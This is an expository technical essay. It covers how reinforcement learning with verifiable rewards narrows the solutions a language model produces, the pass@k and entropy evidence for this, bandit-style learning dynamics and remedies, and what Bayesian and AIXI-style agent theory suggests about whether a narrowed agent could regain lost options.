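# What recovery from reinforcement-learning narrowing implies about optimized agents regaining options

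## What reinforcement learning narrows in a language model, and what would count as losing an option

Reinforcement learning scores what a system does and changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. Developers of language models rely on it heavily, especially for mathematics and programming, and it usually makes a model more accurate on a single attempt. It often also makes the model less varied, so that over many attempts at one problem it tends to repeat itself and can miss solutions it occasionally found before training.

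Researchers have since used several methods to restore part of the lost variety. These recoveries bear on an older worry that optimization permanently narrows the hypotheses any agent considers and the behaviours open to it. How far they resolve that worry depends on what the training narrows and how much has to disappear before an option counts as lost.

### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Drawing one token after another produces a complete answer, so the model also defines a probability distribution over complete answers. Researchers call the distribution from which a model or agent acts its policy. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, which produces the base model.

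In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several attempts at each training problem. A program called a verifier checks each attempt, either by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. The learning is "on-policy", meaning that every update comes from attempts that the current model wrote. An approach that never appears among those attempts is never rewarded, which is one reason narrowing can lead to further narrowing.

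Narrowing here means that a policy's probability concentrates on fewer of the valid outputs it could once produce. Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), is the obvious measure. It is zero when one output is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outputs. Entropy usually falls during RLVR, but the fall is hard to interpret because a model that makes fewer mistakes can lose entropy while keeping every correct method. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) splits the entropy of complete answers into three parts: uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, variety among the right answers, and variety among the wrong ones.

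A second mistake is to rely on the average entropy of the next token, which training software normally logs. It can rise while the variety of final answers falls. This happened with ProRL-1.5B, a small model given an unusually long course of RLVR. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured its average token entropy at 0.52, against 0.44 for its base model, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

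### Counting what many attempts reach

A more direct measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The score on a set of problems is the average over the set. It is ordinary accuracy at k = 1, and at large k it roughly measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

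Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 0.10, and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.9^64, or about 0.999. After training, the model solves one of the problems 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises to 0.45, but its pass@64 falls to 0.50 because more attempts don't help with the second problem. The trained model scores higher with up to six attempts per problem, and the base model scores higher from the seventh on.

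Something similar happens in practice. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The base model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL-1.5B, trained from that base model, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

pass@k does have a blind spot. It registers whether a model solves a problem and ignores how many ways of solving it the model has left. Where someone can list all the valid solutions, a finer measure is available. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solver program lists every valid expression, and coverage is the share of that list which appears in a stated number of attempts. (The same word also serves for the share of problems that a model solves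 within a stated number of attempts.)

### What the measurements show

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) set off the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base or starting models with their RLVR-trained counterparts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using several model families of 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Both models in each pair had the same prompts and sampling settings, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models led when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens and hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128.

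The trained and base models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single model through training. It became much more likely to solve a training problem in one attempt (pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%), but slightly less likely to solve it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%).

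Two checks rule out simple explanations for the gap between the base and trained models at large k. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25 problems. The trained model might also have scored lower because its answers had become too repetitive at the chosen sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are. Raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly but did not close the gap.

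Wu and colleagues sampled up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem, and between 1,024 and 16,384 in other domains, then sorted the correct answers by whether the base model, the trained model or both found them. For a later version of ProRL-1.5B, both models found 2,388 correct answers, the base model alone found another 175, and the trained model alone found another 48. The trained model therefore lost between three and four correct answers for each one it gained, but kept about 93% of those the base model found. Larger models lost fewer answers. One with 14 billion parameters lost 23 and gained 8. This count treats different derivations of the same answer as one, so a model could lose most of its methods for a problem and still appear to have lost nothing.

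The pass@k curves from 2025 now need some correction. Yang points out that estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang retested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at the response lengths common in earlier work. Only one model showed a statistically supported crossing, and only narrowly. None did after correction for multiple tests.

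Length limits also distort the comparison, because base models give rambling answers and a truncated answer scores zero. One model pair, tested on the same 1,000 problems, showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, a visible but unsupported crossing at 16,000, and a supported one at 32,000. On 1,060 fresh competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, two models of 1.5 billion parameters showed real crossings and two of 7 billion showed no supported loss.

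Yang then trained four models from one base model with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, and sampled each up to 4,096 times on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind.

These results support a narrower claim than the early charts suggested. RLVR does reduce the range of problems some models can solve, but the loss is uneven. In Yang's analysis, the average hard problem becomes easier after training, and the trained model falls behind the base model at large k because it keeps giving the same wrong answer on 2–3% of the problems the base model solved. The comparisons cover only open models of at most 32 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems now in use.

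### Why narrowed behaviour can stand for narrowed hypotheses

The older worry concerns what an agent can still think of as well as what it does. A result about a common variant of the training connects the two. Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π0(y)],

where π is the policy in training and π0 the base model. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π puts probability on outputs that π0 made rare. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the price of drifting.

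Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed what the best possible policy under this objective looks like:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Written in terms of π*, the objective equals β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of an agent's states.

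The formula has the same form as Bayes' theorem, in which the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the likelihood of the evidence. Each possible output corresponds to a hypothesis, the base model supplies the prior, and the reward supplies the evidence. On this reading, a policy that has almost stopped producing an approach resembles a reasoner who has almost ruled out a hypothesis.

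For example, suppose the base model answers correctly by method A 9% of the time, correctly by method B 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct output by e^5, about 148, before rescaling. Method A then rises to about 85% and method B to about 9%, while wrong answers fall to about 6%. Method B is more common than before, but method A is still nine times as likely. An ideal KL-penalised update therefore reduces errors without changing the relative frequencies of correct methods.

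Real training often departs from this ideal by omitting the KL penalty. Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared algorithms, following earlier practice. Without it, the expected reward is the same however the model divides probability among correct answers, even if it puts everything on method A, so chance differences in sampling and updating determine which methods survive. Korbak and colleagues note that if a single output scores highest, the optimal policy produces only that output, however good the exploration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to narrow to the expected-reward objective itself, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

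The other departure is that a policy may be far from the optimum even with the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) stresses that the Bayesian description holds as training converges, and adds that explicit penalties often change little compared with simply stopping early. The pass@k results also suggest that policies miss the optimum. Under the formula, the chance of a correct answer rises on every problem that the base model sometimes solves, so pass@k could not fall at any k. But when Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without it. Models whose pass@k falls are therefore poor examples of Bayesian updating. Their narrowing is partly a fault of the training procedure, and the disappearance of an output is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge behind it.

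People disagreed from the start about whether narrowing is a fault. A commenter on the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* objected that the best action is usually not random, so a good policy should often converge on one output, and anyone who wants ten different samples should reward difference directly. Another participant replied that it depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. For the question of regaining options, the commenter's objection holds only as long as the reward remains correct. If the reward was mistaken or the task changes, the agent needs the outputs it discarded.

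By then, alignment writers were calling the phenomenon "mode collapse". Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described it in an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. In the original title, the author attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is based on people's preferences. The author later learned that OpenAI had not trained the model that way and added a correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF.

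So reinforcement learning is not the only way to narrow a policy, but supervised training, in which a model imitates worked examples, does not always narrow one. Wu and colleagues trained one base model both ways on the same data. On Minerva, with 256 attempts per problem, the supervised version gained 28 problems and lost 18, while the reinforcement-learning version gained 12 and lost 34.

### Four grades of loss

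People who say that training has "removed" an option may mean any of four things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The option may only have become less likely. If a solution's probability drops from 10% to 1%, 64 attempts find it 47% of the time instead of nearly always. The remedy is to sample more, which takes more computation. Much of what is called collapse is this kind of change. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability above zero, so Yu and colleagues define collapse as concentration and do not require any option to vanish. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty also leaves every option some probability, provided the reference policy did.

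An option may also be unseen at a practical sampling budget. Yang calculates that a model with a success rate of 1 in 100 will succeed at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time, while a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 will do so 2.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a solution does not appear in k attempts, its probability is below roughly 3/k with 95% confidence, or below about 0.00037 for 8,192 attempts. Whether an option counts as unseen therefore depends on the budget and partly on chance. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) counts a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. It has to allow for sampling noise in the problems that seem to enter or leave the solvable set, because a model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 will fail all 256 attempts about 37% of the time.

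More seriously, the model may be unable to carry out the option even when something else starts it. Researchers can test this by giving the model the opening of a solution and checking whether it can finish. Zhou and Li call the chance of starting down a path "access" and the chance of finishing it "execution", and a model can lose access while keeping execution. The best evidence that execution can fail too is Yang's small group of collapsed problems. On most of them, the trained models did not recover even when given as much as 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning. Truncation and formatting do not explain these failures, since over 99% of the attempts on these problems ended normally with a clearly marked answer.

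Last, the option may be beyond recovery by any process the agent has. The older worry is about this grade, which differs in kind from the others because it depends on the agent's equipment as well as its policy. A laboratory that has kept the base model's weights can undo any loss by loading them again. An agent with the same policy but no such copy has only further sampling, further training and whatever verifier it can consult. Retraining might restore a solution the agent can no longer execute, while a solution that is only very rare might stay lost because nothing prompts the agent to look for it. The pass@k studies cannot settle whether an option is lost in this sense, because they compare two fixed models and the people running them always have the base model.

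Few authors address the whole question of whether a narrowed agent could regain its options, but four arguments from work on separate questions bear on it. The first is that learning from one's own behaviour cannot undo narrowing. The second is that a narrowed agent would neither notice the missing options nor want them back. The third, which opposes the first two, is that the options are still there and the model has only stopped starting them. The fourth is that recovery does happen but depends on something saved from before the narrowing. Most of the experiments behind these arguments were designed to build models that reason better, not to test claims about optimized agents in general.

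## The case that learning from one's own behaviour cannot undo narrowing

A model in on-policy training learns only from its own attempts, so an option that has become rare seldom earns the reward that could make it common again. The verifier also gives no extra reward for rare solutions. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) call the loss of a correct solution irreversible for a model trained this way once the solution's probability falls well below 1/K, where K is the number of attempts per problem in each update.

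The conclusion is right about some options and too strong about others. The simplest learning rule is enough to show which.

### How the learning signal depends on probability

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options, each with its own reward r_a. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, and call the options arms. The agent stores one number θ_a, called a logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

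π_a = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b).

The average reward is r̄ = Σ π_b r_b. A small increase in θ_a raises π_a at the rate π_a(1 − π_a) and lowers each other probability π_b at the rate π_a π_b. The effect on the average reward is therefore

∂r̄/∂θ_a = π_a r_a − π_a Σ_b π_b r_b = π_a(r_a − r̄).

Policy-gradient learning moves each logit in proportion to this slope. If time is measured as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, the expected step is

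dθ_a/dt = π_a(r_a − r̄).

The term in brackets is the option's advantage, or how much better it does than the agent's current average. The factor in front is the option's probability. The whole argument depends on this factor, because if the agent hardly ever chooses an option, its probability barely changes even when its advantage is large.

Take three options. A and B are equally good, C is bad, and A already dominates. The average reward is 0.999.

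| Option | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998 | 1 | 0.001 | +0.000998 |
| B | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | +0.000001 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | −0.999 | −0.000999 |

A and B have the same advantage, but A's logit rises about a thousand times as fast, so A becomes more probable relative to B. This continues as long as C has any probability left. Close to this starting point, the logarithm of C's probability falls about twice as fast as the logarithm of B's, so by the time C is 100 times rarer, B is about 10 times rarer. The training removes a good alternative as a by-product of removing errors, even without bad luck in sampling.

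If B now has a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0.9, with C left out, B's probability grows at a rate of about 0.2 × π_B² while it is small. The wait before B takes over is then about 1/(0.2 × π_B), where π_B is B's starting probability. That is 5,000 units of time if B starts at one in a thousand and 5 million if it starts at one in a million. Each tenfold drop in B's starting probability makes the wait ten times longer.

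Bad options make the wait longer. With C's probability back at 0.001, the average reward drops to 0.8992, slightly below A's reward. A's logit then rises by about 0.0008 per unit of time and B's by only 0.0001, so B, the better option, loses ground at first. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. The agent's occasional bad choices lower its average reward, which makes its usual choice look good by comparison. In this example, B gains on A only when B is at least 4.5 times as common as C.

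The effect can be large even in tiny problems. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent choosing among three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In one run, the agent started with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, respectively. It drifted towards the second-best option and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. When the first two probabilities were swapped, so that the best option started at 5%, the agent converged quickly.

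Mei and colleagues also proved that an agent following the exact slope converges to the best option. After time t, the shortfall in reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best option ever has. Real agents estimate the slope from sampled rewards. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that such an agent never settles permanently on a single option, and that it converges to the best policy with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. This guarantee applies only as time goes to infinity. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) calls this "weak" exploration and leaves good rates in finite time as an open problem.

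An agent learning from its own behaviour cannot recover an alternative that is only as good as its current choice, because plain reward gives it no reason to bring that alternative back. A better alternative can return without intervention, but slowly, and only if the agent samples it.

### Collapse among equally good options

The exact slope leaves out chance, and chance makes narrowing worse among equally good options. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a bandit with K good arms, each with reward 1, and one bad arm with reward 0. The agent has a separate logit for each arm, a sufficiently small learning rate and no KL penalty. It learns by either REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which samples one arm at a time, or GRPO, which samples a group of arms, compares each reward with the group's average, and skips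 the group if all the rewards are equal. With either algorithm, the agent ends up always choosing the same good arm, with probability 1.

The proof first shows that the bad arm's probability goes to zero. It then tracks the odds against whichever good arm is leading. These odds fall on average at every step, because the leader's expected gain is at least as large as any rival's and random sampling pushes the arms apart. A positive quantity that never rises on average must converge, and these odds can converge only to zero. With a KL penalty, the arms keep their starting proportions, as the formula for the ideal policy implies.

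The theorem gives no timescale, and a real training run may stop long before it reaches the limit. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct, so its updates become rarer as the errors disappear, and the proof bounds the movement only for groups that contain both good and bad arms. The theorem also assumes that each arm has its own logit, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every problem.

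Theorists disagree about how systematic the collapse is, but in both of the following accounts nothing restores a lost solution. In the model used by *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO preserves the ratio between two correct solutions on average, because the ratio depends only on their scores, which are equal. Variety then disappears only through random drift from one small batch to the next. Lochab and colleagues instead derive a steady push towards the more common solution, as in the three-option example. In their small simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO concentrated on whichever was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, it still collapsed onto an arbitrary one.

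Language models show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built ModeBench, a set of tasks whose checking program also identifies which solution the model found. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms in five domains. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, two correct answers to the same problem differed less often after training. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. After training with one GRPO variant, that number was as low as 22.

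### What drives the narrowing in language models

A bandit has one decision and no shared parameters. Studies from 2025 and 2026 look for the same process in real models by examining single tokens, interactions between problems, and the training schedule.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) traces the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages, meaning tokens in attempts that scored above their group's average. Learning from such a token raises its probability and lowers the probability of the other tokens. The model mostly chooses tokens that are already likely, so this makes them even more likely. Learning from a below-average attempt does the opposite.

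To test this, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model separately on tokens with positive advantages and tokens with negative advantages. Average token entropy ended at 0.015 with positive advantages only, close to the 0.018 of an ordinary GRPO run, and at 0.88 with negative advantages only. The higher-entropy, negative-only model also had wider coverage in mathematics, with an average pass@64 of 73.5% on five benchmarks, against 67.7% for the positive-only model. On coding and instruction-following, however, its pass@64 was lower, at 44.3% against 52.5%.

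Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, found that entropy can collapse without stale data. GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of attempts, so some of its data are slightly out of date. When the team used each batch only once, entropy followed almost the same course, falling from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps.

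Negative advantages do not always protect variety, though. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) points out that when training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, most of the freed probability goes to whichever answer is already most likely, right or wrong. The two findings are compatible because penalizing a wrong answer spreads probability out if that answer is dominant, but mainly raises the probability of the most likely answer if the penalized one is rare, like C in the example above.

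Nguyen and colleagues are chiefly concerned with what they call negative interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes correct answers to another less likely. For a small update on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of a different answer y′ to a different problem x′ changes by approximately

η · A(x, y) · K(x, x′, y, y′),

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and K measures how far the two answers pull the model's parameters in the same direction. If K is negative, a success on one problem counts against the other. A bandit with separate logits has no such effect between problems.

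The team collected four answers per training problem from the base model and tracked how each update changed the probability of the correct ones. The changes became more negative as training went on, and average pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Between pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference was associated with a larger fall in pass@128. This correlation suggests a causal link but does not establish one. A model can assign a lower probability to the base model's exact wording and still retain the solution method, and when it loses the method, both measures fall together.

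One of their cases shows that interference can remove an option even where it is the better one. The Qwen2.5-Math models can solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Reasoning in language was more accurate on the training problems, so training shifted the model towards it. The model also stopped writing code on the Minerva test problems, where code had been more accurate at the start.

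Repairing one ability can also interfere with others. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one problem after another and then returned to an earlier problem. Success on that problem rose again, so on-policy training can recover a weakened ability, provided someone brings the problem back and the model still sometimes solves it. But the average score on the full test fell from 80.16 to 78.47.

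A third explanation is that training continues on problems that are effectively solved. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 at that rate is already indistinguishable from 1. Further updates on the problem cannot improve its pass@256, but they can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

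The team followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 20 passes over its training problems. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went to problems it had nearly mastered. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

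They then restricted the updates to problems with a chosen number of successes in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes lowered it. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly reports that pass@128 fell mainly because the model forgot problems the base model could solve. Training only on hard problems steadily raised pass@128 on problems the base model could not solve, but with prolonged training the model began to forget easy ones.

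These results fit the general argument that behaviours that succeed get more training and crowd out the others. They also weaken its strongest version, because a model that learned only from its own attempts learned to solve problems it had previously failed all 256 times it tried.

### Small probabilities and finite budgets

One objection is that on-policy learning always has some chance of finding a lost option again, because a softmax never assigns an option a probability of exactly zero. The convergence theorems rely on this fact, and the objection is correct for an agent with unlimited time if the lost option is better.

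A finite training run may end before the model samples a rare correct solution. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if correct solutions to a problem have a total probability of 0.002, a group of eight attempts will contain none of them 98.4% of the time, and 92.3% of the time if the probability is 0.01. In GRPO, a group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal. Meanwhile, updates on other problems keep changing the shared parameters, and those updates may make the rare solution even less likely before the model ever samples it.

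Twenty passes with eight attempts each give 160 attempts per problem. If a solution's probability stays at 0.002 throughout, the model has about a 27% chance of producing it at least once. If the probability stays at one in a million, the chance is under 0.02%. Both probabilities are above zero, but at the lower one the solution has almost no chance of being reinforced.

The lack of learning when every attempt fails is partly due to the algorithm. In the overtraining study, each failed attempt scored −1 regardless of how the rest of its group did, so even a group of eight failures changed the model by making those failures less likely. Such an update can lead the model to a correct solution it has never sampled, but it isn't aimed at one, because most of the freed probability goes to answers that are already common.

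### Preventing a loss and reversing one

The narrowing comes from particular features of the learning rule, so changing the rule can slow or stop it. The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds τ times the policy's entropy H to the reward, so the agent gets more reward for keeping its options open. Lochab and colleagues prove that if τ is positive but small enough, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over all the correct options. In principle, the bonus can therefore bring back an equally good alternative, which plain reward cannot do.

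But the bonus changes each logit at the rate −τπ_a(log π_a + H), which again includes the option's own probability. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is gone, B has probability 0.001 and τ is 0.01. B's odds against A then rise by about 1.4% per hundred units of time. If B's probability is instead one in a million, they rise by about 0.003%.

The entropy bonus is also hard to tune in language models. It rewards uncertainty over wrong tokens as well as right ones, and Xu and colleagues warn that it can overwhelm the reward signal late in training. Their method strengthens the updates that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it until the two balance. This kept entropy more stable than the alternatives they tested did.

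Jin and colleagues used a bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below its level before training. Entropy dropped sharply, then climbed back and hovered near that level, and accuracy did not suffer. This reversal happened within a single run, without reloading any earlier weights. However, the recovery was in average token entropy, and the team did not check whether particular lost solutions also came back.

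Mei and Osband change the weighting of the updates instead. Their rule gives more weight to surprising choices that are better than average, and in its extreme form ignores every worse-than-average choice. This removes self-trapping, and the agent escaped from the bad starting point described earlier far sooner than with the ordinary rule. Their bound on the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the dominant option and the best one, but it also contains a factor 1/ε, where ε is the total probability of everything except the dominant option. If the best option is the only other one left, ε is its own probability, and the bound again grows at least as fast as 1/π_B. The rule helps only options that are better than the dominant one, and Mei and Osband give a counterexample in which it stalls once different situations share parameters.

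Most of the other remedies act before the model loses an option. The overtraining study's method gives little or no weight to problems the model already solves, and it matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. Lochab and colleagues penalise uneven use of the correct answers within each group, which can make a rare answer more likely only if the group contains it. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each solution when the model first finds it, then rehearse all the stored solutions equally. They describe this as reversing collapse, but the rehearsal ran throughout training, and it cannot include a solution the model has never found.

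Zhou's method anchors the trained model to the base model on problems where correct solutions are rare, using the trained model's own attempts to estimate its distance from the base model. Zhou states explicitly that the anchor can preserve a rare solution if it acts early, but has nothing to act on once the trained model stops producing that solution.

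## The case that a narrowed agent would neither notice nor want the missing options

Results from agent theory, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, suggest that a narrowed agent might have no reason to think it had lost any options. Its observations would remain consistent with its beliefs, and it would estimate that a search wasn't worth the effort. An agent that did suspect a loss could deliberately test unlikely ideas or retrain itself to try a wider range of actions.

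### Beliefs that evidence cannot revive

Under Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old one, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that very surprising evidence can greatly raise a hypothesis's probability if it starts above zero.

A thought experiment from the alignment literature describes how such an agent would behave if it gave zero probability to anyone having assassinated John F. Kennedy. If it ran the president's security, it would send the guards home. After the shooting, it would dismiss the films as fakes and the witnesses as deluded. But every attempt to expose the conspiracy would fail, so it would come to expect new evidence to point to an assassination too. Eventually it might conclude that the gunman missed and the president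 died of something else at the same instant, through an undetectable miracle, and by then its predictions would be almost the same as everyone else's.

The false belief has become nearly harmless, because the agent now uses another hypothesis in place of the missing one to make its predictions. The false belief has also become very hard for the agent to discover, because those predictions no longer fail. The agent reaches this point only because it keeps receiving evidence about the assassination whatever it believes. It would get no such evidence about an action it never takes.

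An agent can also come to assign zero probability to some possibilities as it learns. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, an agent that learns E gives E a probability of 1 from then on, and gives everything incompatible with E a probability of 0. If E was a misreading, no later observation can correct it.

### An ideal agent that never explores

An agent that rules nothing out can still have this problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts with some positive probability on every computable environment, updates by Bayes' theorem and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does a policy's value, which is a discounted average of its expected rewards.

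Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen starting distribution can tie AIXI to almost any policy. Take any computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the computable environments. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The new mixture, which they call a dogmatic prior, is

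ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so its observations can't favour one over the other. After rescaling, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε), and these weights stay the same as long as the agent follows π. Departing from π has value 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so its expected value is below ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to be worth more than ε.

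With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any departure from the policy π leads to hell, so it keeps following π even if π is worth only 0.02 out of a possible 1. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, the ideal agent still follows it and does worse than an agent that guesses at random.

AIXI would not notice anything wrong either, because its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth as it follows that policy. Its estimates can stay wrong only for actions it does not take.

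Leike and Hutter built this prior specifically to produce the failure, and they regard the machine (in effect, the programming language) that generates it as unnatural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. Both results show only that such a prior exists, not that training tends to produce one. A milder version of the failure could arise quite easily, though, if an agent correctly learned that an option was bad, stopped using it, and then missed a change in circumstances that made it good.

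There are also exceptions. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat of hell doesn't affect its behaviour, and AIXI learns to predict sequences well. Ideal Bayesian agents also converge to the best behaviour in environments where every state remains reachable from every other, if they look further and further ahead.

### Doubted hypotheses and untried behaviours

A probability of one in a million is very different from zero, but how different depends on what it is the probability of. Each bit of evidence for a hypothesis doubles its odds, so 20 bits multiply them by about a million and bring a one-in-a-million hypothesis to about even odds. But if an agent produces a behaviour once in a million attempts, it will take about a million attempts, on average, for the behaviour to occur at all.

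| Starting probability | Evidence needed to bring a hypothesis to even odds | Average number of attempts before a behaviour first occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 bits | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 30 bits | 1 billion |

The evidence needed to accept an improbable hypothesis grows with the logarithm of its improbability, whereas the number of attempts needed to produce an improbable action grows with the improbability itself. Even if each observation is only 1.1 times as likely under the hypothesis as under its rivals, about 145 observations are enough to overcome million-to-one odds against it.

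A hypothesis that the agent thinks unlikely can still recover quickly if every observation bears on it. But the agent learns how well a behaviour works only by trying it. If it doubts a hypothesis about an untried behaviour ("this method would solve the problem"), it also rarely gathers evidence that could change its mind. Suppose each trial supplies one bit of evidence and the agent tries the method once in a million attempts at the problem. It then needs about 20 million attempts to collect 20 bits, unless it tries the method more often as its confidence grows. Under a dogmatic prior, each observation along the usual path supplies zero bits, so no number of them is enough.

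The same difficulty limits the comparison between KL-penalised training and Bayesian inference, because the training scores only the outputs the model samples. Lost behaviours are therefore harder to regain than doubted hypotheses, unless the agent can learn about them indirectly. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of trying a method. If it can watch another agent use the method, or work out what the method would do, it needs something closer to 20 bits of evidence than to a million attempts.

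### When a test is worth its cost

A deliberate test does not have to wait for chance. Suppose an agent gives probability p to the hypothesis that an untried option is better than its current behaviour. If the hypothesis is true, switching would gain it G in total. One conclusive test costs c. By its own lights, the agent should run the test only if

p·G > c.

With p = 10⁻⁶, G = 1,000 and c = 0.01, the expected gain is 0.001, a tenth of the cost, so the agent doesn't run the test. It would run it only if p were above 10⁻⁵.

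If p is accurate, the agent is right to decline the test. Testing a million options of this kind would cost 10,000 and turn up, on average, one improvement worth 1,000. The agent can go wrong if narrowing has made p too low. If a better-informed observer put the chance at one in ten, the test would be worth 100, or 10,000 times its cost. But the agent calculates with its own p, so the error that hides the option also makes the search look wasteful.

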